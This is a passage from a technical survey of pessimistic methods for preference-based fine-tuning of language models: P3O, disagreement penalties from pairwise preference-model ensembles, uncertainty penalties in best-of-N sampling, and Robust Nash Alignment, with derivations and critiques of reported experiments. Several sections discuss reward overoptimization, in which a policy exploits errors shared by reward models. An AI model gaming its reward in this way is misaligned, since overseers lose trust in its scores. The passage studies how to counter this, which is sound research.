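Gupta and colleagues give contradictory accounts of KL divergence. In the main text, they write that REINFORCE stayed closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ than P3O and PRPO did on summarization. In the caption of the plot they cite, they write that the pessimistic methods consistently had lower KL divergence than the conventional ones.

The main text fits the settings better, since REINFORCE's best run used $\tau = 0.1$, ten thousand times the value used for P3O. If the main text is right, P3O changed the policy more than REINFORCE did but avoided REINFORCE's increase in length, which would support the argument against relying on KL divergence as a measure of risk. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward could be good despite a large KL divergence from the reference.

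### The untested restriction

Gupta and colleagues set $\alpha = 0$ for the reported language-model runs. They explain that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ were similar, so changing $\alpha$ would make little difference. Their list of settings includes positive values of $\alpha$ for both tasks, but they give no separate results for those values.

The experiments therefore don't test the additional pull toward $\pi_{\text{data}}$ that motivated P3O. With $\alpha = 0$, the exact objective is the unrestricted pessimistic game that the paper criticizes with a counterexample. The similarity between the starting policy and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ doesn't restore the restriction either, because the opponent's KL penalty is negligible at $\tau = 10^{-5}$. The moving average kept the opponent near familiar responses. The results support combining that average with an adversarial preference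 model, but they provide little evidence about whether restricting the opponent to covered responses helps a language model. A useful test would start from a policy quite different from the one that produced the comparisons and vary $\alpha$ with everything else fixed.

*P3O*, a NeurIPS 2024 abstract, describes an earlier version of the work and also reports strong resistance to overoptimization. Gupta and colleagues released the longer account in March 2025 and have not posted a revision. No independent replication appears to exist as of December 2026. Ahmed and colleagues also train a preference adversary on TL;DR, but they compare their method with Nash-MD, not P3O.

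## Penalties from disagreement among pairwise preference models

P3O must train an adversarial preference model alongside the policy. A simpler approach fixes the learned preferences and subtracts a penalty wherever they are uncertain. Ye and colleagues analyse such an algorithm in an appendix. They give no practical way to compute the penalty, but it is easy to approximate roughly by training several preference models and measuring how much they disagree.

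### The uncertainty bonus

The learner fits $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood, then chooses for each prompt

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \Big\{\hat P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\Gamma(\pi,\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\},$$

with the penalty

$$\Gamma(\pi,\pi') = \sup_{Q\in\mathcal P} \frac{\big|Q(\pi\succ\pi') - \hat P(\pi\succ\pi')\big|}{\sqrt{L + \sum_{i=1}^n \big(Q(y_i\succ y_i'\mid x_i) - \hat P(y_i\succ y_i'\mid x_i)\big)^2}}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{2L}.$$

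As before, $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate models divided by $\delta$. The penalty $\Gamma$ is large if some candidate would change the result of the contest a lot while barely changing the predictions on the dataset. With high probability, the true model's summed squared distance from $\hat P$ is at most $L$, so its denominator is at most $\sqrt{2L}$ and the error of $\hat P$ on the contest is at most $\beta\Gamma$.

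In the earlier example with $L = 16.8$, A won 62.5% of 550 comparisons with B. If candidates can give this pair any value while matching $\hat P$ elsewhere, the penalty is about 0.24, so the lower estimate is 0.39, compared with 0.45 from the plausible set. For a pair that never occurs in the data, the penalty is $\sqrt2$ times the largest difference between any candidate's value for that pair and $\hat P$'s, so the lower estimate may be negative.

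Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\hat\pi,\pi') \ \le\ 4\sqrt{\frac{2L\tilde C}{n}} - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The coefficient $\tilde C$ is at least as large as the $C$ of the plausible-set algorithm, because the worst candidate can differ between prompts. In return, the bound has a negative KL term. The left side of the bound can't be negative, since $\hat\pi$ scores 1/2 against itself, so the theorem also limits how far the learned policy can be from the Nash policy.

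The appendix uses two versions of the penalty, and the theorem mixes them. The formula above averages over responses before measuring the error, which lets errors on different pairs cancel. The other version computes a penalty for every pair and then averages them, so it is more pessimistic. The KL term in the bound requires the pair-by-pair version, but $\tilde C$ belongs to the averaged one. The square-root term alone is still valid for the averaged penalty, but the pair-by-pair penalty needs a larger coefficient.

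Computing $\Gamma$ exactly still requires a search over all candidate models. But the pair-by-pair version doesn't depend on either policy, so a learner with a good estimate of it doesn't need an adversary that adapts during training. Ye and colleagues consider the plausible set more generally applicable but note that pointwise penalties may be easier to approximate.

### Replacing the penalty with the spread of several models

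Suppose a developer trains $K$ pairwise preference models with different random seeds or on different parts of the data. They should mostly agree on pairs like those in the dataset and may disagree elsewhere. With $\bar P$ for their mean prediction and $s$ for the standard deviation, the penalized preference is

$$\underline P(y\succ y') = \bar P(y\succ y') - \kappa\,s(y,y'),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another option is to use the lowest of the $K$ predictions. Here is an example with three models and $\kappa = 1$:

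| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.650 | 0.147 | 0.503 | 0.45 |
| B beats A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.350 | 0.147 | 0.203 | 0.20 |

The penalized values for the two orders add up to 0.706, and the minimums to 0.65, so the game is no longer symmetric.

Subtracting the variance (0.022) instead of the standard deviation would lower A's value only to 0.63, so a variance penalty needs a much larger weight to have a similar effect. The minimum becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the minimum is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models and 1.54 with ten. The guarantee for $\Gamma$ does not extend to any of these rules, because a few trained models may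 all lie far from the worst plausible one.

Averaging over opponents before measuring disagreement is less conservative, as with SPAC's on-average pessimism, because disagreements about different opponents can cancel.

### Where the penalty enters training

The KL-regularized self-play update replaces the win rate of $y$ with the average of $\underline P(y\succ y')$ over responses $y'$ sampled from the current policy. As in the game with a plausible set, this favours responses that the policy already gives, because comparing a response with itself incurs no penalty. Suppose the policy answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Under the mean prediction, A always scores 0.15 higher than B. With the penalty from the table, A's lead becomes $0.15 + 0.147\,(2p-1)$, which is 0.006 when $p$ is 1% and 0.294 when $p$ is 99%. This bias is sensible if the data cover the starting policy well. If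 the starting policy favours poorly covered responses, the penalty makes them harder to displace.

The penalty can also enter a direct loss on labelled pairs. Let $q$ be the penalized probability that the recorded winner beats the loser, and let $h$ be $\tau$ times the difference between their log-ratios to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A version of DPO with soft labels minimizes

$$-q\log\sigma(h) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-h),$$

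which is smallest at $h = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Suppose A is the recorded winner and $\tau = 0.1$. The mean of 0.65 would make A about 490 times as likely relative to B as it is under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the penalized value of 0.503 would raise the ratio by only 12%. The minimum of 0.45 would make B about seven times as likely relative to A, even though the label and the mean both favour A. To avoid such reversals, $q$ should never fall below 1/2.

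A more basic weakness of the direct loss is that it uses the same pairs that trained the preference models, where they should disagree least, and leaves out the new responses that most need a penalty. It therefore mainly reduces the effect of ambiguous labels. In self-play, the preference models score new responses, so the penalty can act where training data are sparse. *Soft Specialists* (2026) instead uses an ensemble of policies, each with its own Bradley–Terry likelihood in a DPO-style loss, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty about whether to refuse a prompt.

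The main drawback of a pairwise ensemble is the number of model calls it needs. $m$ responses form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so $K$ models need $Km(m-1)/2$ calls per prompt. With five models and eight responses, that is 140 calls, compared with 40 for five scalar reward models. The 140 calls double to 280 if each model must evaluate every pair in both orders to cancel position bias.

A suitable architecture removes most of this difference. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use models that convert each response into a vector of 16 numbers and compute the preference from two such vectors. Each model then processes each response only once, for a total of 40 passes across the five models, and comparing the vectors takes almost no compute. These models can represent cycles, and their predictions for the two orders always add up to one, so the spread is the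 same in either order. All five models must still fit in memory.

### Reward-model ensembles and shared errors

Most of the evidence on ensembles comes from scalar rewards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied three ways to combine reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They point out that the mean is not pessimistic, because a policy can still exploit one member that greatly overrates a response. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response.

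That condition fails when all members make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that all members share some errors and that these remain exploitable. The ensembles in that study worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training than when they differed only during it.

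Afrin and Shihab explain why disagreement cannot reveal shared errors. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_k$ with the same variance for every model. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb E[\text{spread}^2] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Adding models reduces only the independent part of the error, and the spread of their scores contains no information about the shared error $c$. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, five models reduce error only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number only as much as two. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the models' scores without outside information or further assumptions.

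Their analysis concerns scalar scores, but the same problem affects pairwise models. Suppose three models estimate that an unfamiliar response beats a familiar one with probabilities 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68, but the true probability is 0.10. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the mean estimate only from 0.70 to 0.68. This could happen if all three models learned from the same data that longer answers usually win, since they would then overrate a long, repetitive answer by similar amounts.

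Models in an ensemble can also disagree because annotators do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight scalar reward models so that the share of models scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Penalizing disagreement in such an ensemble would penalize responses that divide people, even if the ensemble predicted the division exactly.

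### A test with five pairwise models

Formenti and colleagues tested a pairwise ensemble directly by fine-tuning five models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on about 10,000 comparisons from a separate set of prompts. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled the comparisons. On 37,614 new comparisons, the individual models matched its labels 74.1–75.2% of the time, and their mean prediction matched them 75.7% of the time. Averaging helped very little, as one would expect if the models shared most of their errors, although ambiguous pairs and inconsistent labels could also explain this.

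Disagreement did predict errors somewhat. Accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of the comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% on the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. But the tenth with the highest variance contained only about a sixth of all errors.

A simpler measure, the closeness of the mean prediction to 1/2, ranked errors better, at 70.7%, but that does not make it a better penalty. When two responses are nearly tied, even a perfect preference model will often disagree with a single label. Formenti and colleagues also note that an opponent could maximize this measure by copying the policy's response, which guarantees a tie. The spread is zero in that case. Pessimism requires an estimate of how much a model overestimates a win rate, and accuracy on yes-or-no labels measures this only indirectly.

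The relation between variance and error also changed when policies optimized for disagreement. Formenti and colleagues trained one policy to write responses on which the five models agreed, and a second policy to reply with responses on which they disagreed. Mean variance rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139 on new prompts, but the share of pairs on which the ensemble favoured the wrong response fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The ensemble still erred more often than average on the high-variance pairs in the trained policies' output. A penalty weight chosen on the original responses may therefore be wrong once the policy has changed.

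The policy trained for agreement is the closest the study comes to a pessimistic policy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash preferred this policy's responses 54.9% of the time to those of a policy trained with the Nash method of Munos and colleagues, although its training didn't reward winning. The comparison doesn't show that training for agreement caused the improvement, because the policy also trained for 500 steps, compared with 63 for the Nash policy, and could write up to 1,500 tokens per response, compared with 512.

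Formenti and colleagues also describe a variant that adds the probability of losing to the disagreement term. With $\lambda$ as the weight on losing, the first policy solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E\big[\lambda\,P_k(y\succ y') - s(y,y')^2\big],$$

where $P_k$ is one member of the ensemble and the second policy can see $y$ before it replies. Apart from this order of play, and with KL penalties added, it is the game of Ye and colleagues with the variance in place of $\beta\Gamma$. Formenti and colleagues report that this variant finds about as many high-disagreement pairs as the original, but they don't report the quality of the resulting policy.

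This seems to be the largest published test of a pairwise ensemble as of December 2026, though it uses small models and no human labels. No large experiment appears to have trained an offline policy on pairwise preferences with a disagreement penalty and measured whether the policy improved.

Results for scalar rewards may not carry over to pairwise preference models. Formenti and colleagues give an example in which every pair of responses receives the same number of labels and a scalar reward explains the preferences. A reward model can combine all the comparisons involving a response, while an unrestricted pairwise model must estimate each pair separately. With 100 responses and a 5% chance of failure, their error bound is about six times as large for the pairwise model as for the reward model. Neural networks also share information between pairs, so the difference may be smaller in practice,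 but a pairwise model may still need a stronger penalty.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Reward models in an ensemble can share most of their network, which takes much less memory than using separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one encoder with a separate linear layer for each reward model and takes the minimum of their scores. However, errors in the encoder affect every reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses either ten rewards per response or a single language model prompted to give a range.

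Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. They take the vector $e(x,y)$ from its last layer and estimate the uncertainty of a reward as

$$b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all responses in the dataset and $b$ sets the width of the margin. The estimate is small if the data contain many responses with similar vectors. The learner computes $M^{-1}$ once, after which each estimate costs far less than running another network. The formula rests on a theorem about infinitely wide networks, so it gives no strict guarantee for a real one.

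A similar formula would work for pairwise models. Suppose every candidate differs from $\hat P$ by a linear function of a feature vector $z(y,y')$. Ignoring the constant $L$ in its denominator, the pair-by-pair version of $\Gamma$ becomes

$$\Gamma(y,y') = \sqrt{z(y,y')^\top\Big(\sum_i z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1} z(y,y')}.$$

This needs no ensemble or search over models, but the features must capture whatever makes an unfamiliar pair unreliable. If the network represents a repetitive answer and a detailed one by nearly the same vector, the formula will treat both as familiar.

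Zhang, Ton and colleagues also avoid penalizing each response separately. Their algorithm, AdvPO, finds the last-layer weights that give the policy the lowest average reward. This is less conservative than penalizing each response, for the same reason that averaging over opponents first is less conservative.

### Pessimism when choosing among sampled responses

A penalty can also help without any policy training. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ tends to produce more good responses, but also more that the reward model overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overestimate of the chosen response by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log N}$, apart from an offset common to all responses. This term grows by 73% when $N$ increases from 8 to 512.

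Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network should do worse on unusual responses, so they subtract its squared error from the reward. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per prompt. The auxiliary network saw only responses to GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$:

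| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. The penalty therefore does more than correct for uncertainty, because it also favors typical responses, which were more often correct. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model's top choice has the wrong answer and lacks the required answer format.

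The error signal was more useful when the small network had to reproduce the reward model's own features than when it had to reproduce random ones. With the same penalty weight, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.0% and 74.9%, respectively. A more powerful network fitted the features better but led to worse response selection, apparently because it could also reproduce the features of unusual responses. Low training error is therefore a poor guide for choosing the network.

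For pairwise preferences, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* uses an equilibrium instead of choosing the highest-scoring response. It samples $N$ responses, evaluates $\hat P$ on every pair, and computes the Nash policy of the resulting table, without an uncertainty penalty. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of $\hat P$ on pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its rarest response probability $1/C$, the duality gap is at most $3\varepsilon C$ when $N$ is large enough. With 1,000 equally likely responses, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00033.

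A matching lower bound limits how much a penalty could help. In its proof, $\hat P$ slightly favours $y_1$ over $y_2$, but the true preference could be stronger or reversed. The error is the same size in both cases, so a learner that knew $\hat P$ was unreliable on this pair still could not tell which response is better. A penalty can still help on easier problems, where the Nash policy does not depend on the uncertain responses.

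With 64 samples and an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the method raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on TL;DR and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Choosing the response with the highest average win rate did nearly as well, at 72.5% and 45.7%. Each test used 100 prompts, so the differences between the two methods are well within sampling error. The TL;DR win rate was still rising at 64 samples, so the experiment didn't reach the point where overoptimization might make a penalty useful.

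A penalty would be easy to add here. The learner could fill the table with $\underline P$ and solve for the policy and its opponent separately by linear programming, which does not require symmetry. Both would be limited to responses sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which would keep the opponent close to the data if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ resembles the data policy. With 64 samples, five ordinary pairwise models would need 10,080 calls per prompt, compared with 320 for five models that encode each response separately.

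## Robust Nash Alignment: an adversary that alters the preference model

Robust Nash Alignment starts from one estimated preference model instead of an ensemble. An adversary picks the opponent and may also alter the estimated preferences within a fixed total budget. Ahmed and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when each prompt has a short list of possible responses, and they adapt it to language models. However, the guarantee is too weak to be informative in most of the settings they test. The budget also does not account for how much data supports each preference.

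### A ball around the estimated preferences

For a prompt with $m$ possible responses, the learned model gives a table of win probabilities $\hat p_{ij} = \hat P(y_i \succ y_j)$. The distance of another table $p$ from this estimate is

$$D(p) = \sum_{i<j} \left[\, p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}} \right].$$

Each term is a Bernoulli KL divergence, the KL divergence between two biased coins. The ambiguity ball of radius $\rho$ contains every table with $D(p) \le \rho$. At $\rho = 0.2$, the adversary can lower one evenly matched comparison from 50% to about 20%, or lower three of them to about 32% each. The learner looks for the policy

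$$\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ \min_{D(p)\le\rho}\ J_p(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $J_p$ is the regularized payoff under the table $p$. If the true preferences lie in the ball, the policy's true payoff against any opponent is at least its worst-case value.

Ahmed and colleagues motivate robust Nash alignment with what they call fragile consensus, where a narrow and possibly mistaken margin determines the policy. Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 53% of the time, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 80% of the time, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ 80% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ about 48% of the time each. If $y_1$ really beats $y_2$ only 47% of the time, the Nash policy always gives $y_2$. So a small change in preferences can change the Nash policy abruptly, unlike in Munos and colleagues' example with three annotator types, where it changed smoothly.

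The mistake does little harm, though, because always answering $y_2$ beats the old policy only 52.9% of the time. More generally, the error in the policy's guaranteed win rate can't exceed the largest error in any win probability. Reversing a narrow margin can therefore change the policy a lot, but only large errors in the estimated preferences can do serious harm.

### Why the exact problem is hard

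The adversary chooses the opponent and the table together, which leads to the same concave minimization as the plausible set of Ye and colleagues. When the policy and opponent are fixed, choosing the table is a convex problem, as the appendix of Ahmed and colleagues shows, although their main text suggests it may be NP-hard. With three responses, a numerical search can still find the optimum.

### Four players instead of a hard limit

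The tractable version replaces the limit on $D(p)$ with a price $\gamma$:

$$F(\pi,\gamma,\pi',p) = J_p(\pi,\pi') + \gamma\,\big(D(p)-\rho\big).$$

The policy and the multiplier $\gamma$ maximize $F$, while the opponent and the preference table minimize it. When the table exceeds its budget, $\gamma$ rises and increases the penalty on further changes.

Standard convergence proofs require $F$ to be jointly convex in the opponent and the table. If the opponent's probabilities change by a total of $s$ and the table changes by a distance $t$, the two KL terms add at least $\frac{\tau}{2}s^2 + 2\gamma t^2$ to $F$ beyond its linear approximation. The win rate, which multiplies the opponent's probabilities by the entries of the table, can subtract up to $st$. The sum is never negative, and $F$ is therefore convex, if $\tau\gamma \ge 1/4$. Ahmed and colleagues therefore require $\gamma$ to stay above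 a floor $\gamma_{\min}$ with $\tau\gamma_{\min} \ge 1/4$.

All four players then move at once by optimistic mirror descent. Each uses the extrapolated gradient $\hat g_t = 2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which anticipates the next change and reduces circling:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{t+1}(y_i) &\propto \pi_t(y_i)\,e^{\eta \hat g_i}, & g_i &= \textstyle\sum_j \pi'(y_j)\,p_{ij} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)},\\
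\pi'_{t+1}(y_j) &\propto \pi'_t(y_j)\,e^{-\eta \hat g_j}, & g_j &= \textstyle\sum_i \pi(y_i)\,p_{ij} + \tau\log\frac{\pi'(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)},\\
\operatorname{logit} p_{t+1,ij} &= \operatorname{logit} p_{t,ij} - \eta\,\hat g_{ij}, & g_{ij} &= w_{ij} + \gamma\,(\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} - \operatorname{logit}\hat p_{ij}),\\
\gamma_{t+1} &= \gamma_t + \eta\,\hat g_\gamma, & g_\gamma &= D(p)-\rho.
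\end{aligned}$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $w_{ij} = \pi(y_i)\pi'(y_j) - \pi(y_j)\pi'(y_i)$. After each step, the algorithm moves any out-of-range value back into its allowed range. Win probabilities must stay between a small $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

When the policy gives $y_i$ and the opponent gives $y_j$ more often than the reverse, the weight $w_{ij}$ is positive and the adversary lowers $p_{ij}$. If the two policies are identical, every $w_{ij}$ is zero and the table gradually returns to the estimate.

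### What the theorems guarantee

Let $g(\pi)$ be a policy's worst-case value in the original problem and $V$ the highest such value. Theorem 2 states that, apart from an error of up to $\delta$ caused by the limits on win probabilities, the four-player game never overstates $g(\pi)$ and understates it by at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$. Theorem 3 adds that, after $T$ rounds with a suitable step size, the average policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

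$$V - g(\bar\pi)\ \le\ \frac{8L(D_1+D_2)}{T} + \rho\gamma_{\min} + \delta.$$

The constant $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change and grows in proportion to $1/\delta$. $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how far the two sides may move from their starting points. If $\delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the first and last terms shrink at that rate too, but more training does not reduce $\rho\gamma_{\min}$.

In both theorems, this middle term disappears under the additional assumption that the best multiplier is at least $\gamma_{\min}$ for every policy and opponent. That assumption can't hold, because it fails when the policy and the opponent are identical. Altering the table then has no effect on the payoff, so the adversary leaves it unchanged. The multiplier contributes $-\gamma\rho$, which is largest at $\gamma = 0$, so the best multiplier is below any positive $\gamma_{\min}$.

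Each round takes time and memory proportional to $m^2$. With eight responses, the learned preference model has to score 28 pairs, once each, before training starts. The main problem is the number of rounds, because $L$ is at least $\tau e^{1/\tau}$ divided by the smallest probability in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\tau = 0.05$ with three equally likely responses, $L$ is at least about 73 million. The theorem then requires a step size below two billionths and more than 100 billion rounds to bring the first term down to 0.01. Ahmed and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with a step size of 0.05, so the bound is probably very loose.

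### The guarantee at the published settings

The small games use $\tau = 0.05$, so $\gamma_{\min}$ must be at least 5. The term $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ is then at least 0.5 at $\rho = 0.1$, 1 at $\rho = 0.2$ and 2 at $\rho = 0.4$. A guarantee with an error of 1/2 or more is uninformative, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ meets it without any training. The best worst-case value $V$ is at most 1/2, since the opponent can copy the policy, and the worst-case value of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at least zero.

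The condition on $\gamma_{\min}$ also weakens the adversary. For a given opponent, the table that minimizes $F$ shifts each log-odds by $-w_{ij}/\gamma$. With $\gamma \ge 1/(4\tau)$, these shifts use at most $2\tau^2$ of the budget and lower the policy's win rate by at most $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.05$, the adversary uses at most 0.005 of its budget of 0.2 and lowers the win rate by at most five percentage points. The budget never binds, so the best multiplier is always $\gamma_{\min}$, and the optimal policy of the four-player game is the same for $\rho = 0.1$, 0.2 and 0.4.

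A larger $\tau$ would make the guarantee meaningful but leave the policy little room to improve on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\tau = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the middle term can be as small as 0.05, but the policy can make a response at most 2.7 times as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does.

Ahmed and colleagues state that their experiments "verify no guarantee", and none of the three runs the algorithm exactly as analysed. The experiment on small games solves the adversary's problem exactly, the reranking experiment alternates between the opponent and the table, and the summarization experiment relies on sampling. Some reranking runs have budgets small enough for the bound to be informative, but they use $\gamma_{\min} = 0.02$, whereas the theorem requires at least 2.5 even at the largest $\tau$ tried.

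### Nash-MD as the baseline

The comparisons are with Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, which treats the estimated preferences as exact. In each round the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference:

$$\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

The regularized self-play update is the same except that its opponent is $\pi_t$ instead of the blend. With suitable step sizes, the latest Nash-MD policy satisfies

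$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T)\ \le\ \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)},$$

and the bound doesn't get worse when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives some responses very low probability.

In the version of Nash-MD for text, a weight of 0 on the reference gives ordinary self-play, and a weight of 1 trains against the fixed reference. When Munos and colleagues tested it on summarization, the policy trained with a weight of 0.125 beat the one trained by self-play 59% of the time and the one trained against the fixed reference 84% of the time. Nash-MD is therefore a sensible baseline, but only the summarization experiment of Ahmed and colleagues uses it. In their other two experiments, "NashMD" refers to optimistic mirror descent on the unaltered table.

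### Sixty small games

The first experiment uses 60 cyclic games like the fragile example above. Each game has three responses. One pairwise preference probability exceeds 50% by 1.5 to 4 percentage points, and the other two exceed it by 25 to 40 points. The table compares the worst-case values of the robust policy and the baseline, using the same radius in training and evaluation.

| Radius $\rho$ | Gain over the baseline | Share of the gap to the optimum closed |
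|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

The robust policy did better in all 60 games at each radius. This is good evidence that the robust objective differs from the ordinary one and that training can nearly reach the robust optimum when the adversary's problem is solved exactly. The gains were modest, at 1.6 to 4.9 points of regularized payoff.

Hedging against too large a ball hurt performance. Policies trained at $\rho = 0.4$ did worse than the baseline in every game when evaluated at $\rho = 0.05$, and beat it in only a quarter of the games at $\rho = 0.1$.

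The budgets are also large for a study of narrow margins. Reversing the narrow margin requires a budget of about 0.003. Reversing a wide one requires 0.14 to 0.51, not 0.5 or more as Ahmed and colleagues state. The adversary can therefore reverse a wide margin in about a quarter of wide-margin games at $\rho = 0.2$, and in about four fifths at $\rho = 0.4$. By the usual large-sample approximation, a 95% confidence region has a radius of 0.2 when each pair has only about 20 comparisons. A developer who used this radius with more data would be hedging against errors that the data already rule out.

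### Reranking continuations of film reviews

The second experiment starts from the first sentence of each of 8,000 IMDb reviews. A small language model writes eight continuations for each one, and the policy chooses among them. Three scoring rules simulate groups of annotators who prefer detailed, concise or balanced text. The estimated preferences are the average of the three.

Ahmed and colleagues then sampled 600 altered preference tables per prompt and measured the share of tables under which the robust policy won at least half its contests against the baseline. At $\tau = 0.01$, this share ranged from 76.6% to 98.6% across the 25 combinations of training and evaluation radius. A policy that won 50.1% of its contests under every table would have a share of 100%, and so would an exact copy of the baseline, because ties count as wins.

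The results suggest that the score is a poor measure of robustness. Random changes to the table help the robust policy about as often as they hurt it, so a score well above 50% mostly means that the robust policy already beats or ties the baseline under the unaltered estimate. Because the score omits the KL penalty, a converged Nash policy can lose under the estimate, but only to a policy further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The robust policy's advantage may therefore come from weaker regularization toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which Ahmed and colleagues could check by reporting each policy's KL divergence from it.

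If robust training were responsible, a larger training radius should help most under large alterations, but at $\tau = 0.01$ it never did. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.15 lowered the score from 84.4% to 76.6% under the largest alterations in that comparison. Scores were highest at $\tau = 0.05$, where every training radius up to 0.1 gave nearly the same result.

### The sampled version for text

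A language model has too many possible responses to list in a table, so the text version uses samples. The policy and the opponent are separate small adapters on the same frozen model, which also serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each step, both generate a summary of the same post, and the learned preference model estimates the probability $q$ that the policy's summary beats the opponent's. A small network with seven inputs then shifts the log-odds of $q$ to produce the altered probability $p$.

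The policy receives $p$ as its reward and the opponent receives $-p$, each minus a KL penalty. Both take a policy-gradient step. The small network then takes three gradient steps to lower the sum of the average $p$ and $\gamma$ times the amount by which the average divergence exceeds $\rho$. Finally, the multiplier $\gamma$ rises if the average divergence is above $\rho$ and falls if it is below.

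This needs much less memory than P3O, which trains a full-sized adversarial preference model. But the small network can only make changes that depend on its seven inputs, so it can't single out a bad summary unless those inputs distinguish it from others. In the small games, $\rho$ limits the sum over all pairs for a prompt, but here it limits the average over sampled comparisons. At $\rho = 0.01$, the adversary can lower the preference probability in every evenly matched comparison from 50% to 43%, and at $\rho = 0.05$ to 34%.

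Ahmed and colleagues point out that the policy and the opponent start out identical, so the adversary gains nothing by altering the preferences until the two differ. Early training therefore behaves like the ordinary method.

### Results on summarization

The main test fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TL;DR with $\tau = 0.005$. PairRM supplies the estimated preferences, adjusted so that its predictions for the two orders of a pair add up to one. These predictions differ from the closest Bradley–Terry fit by 3.1 percentage points on average, and 1.4% of tested triples form a cycle. Additional runs replace PairRM with a Bradley–Terry model trained on 83,573 comparisons, and some also use a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

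The table gives the percentage of 1,000 posts on which each outside judge preferred the robust policy's summary to Nash-MD's.

| Preference model | Policy | $\rho$ | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Gemma-4 31B | Nemotron-3 |
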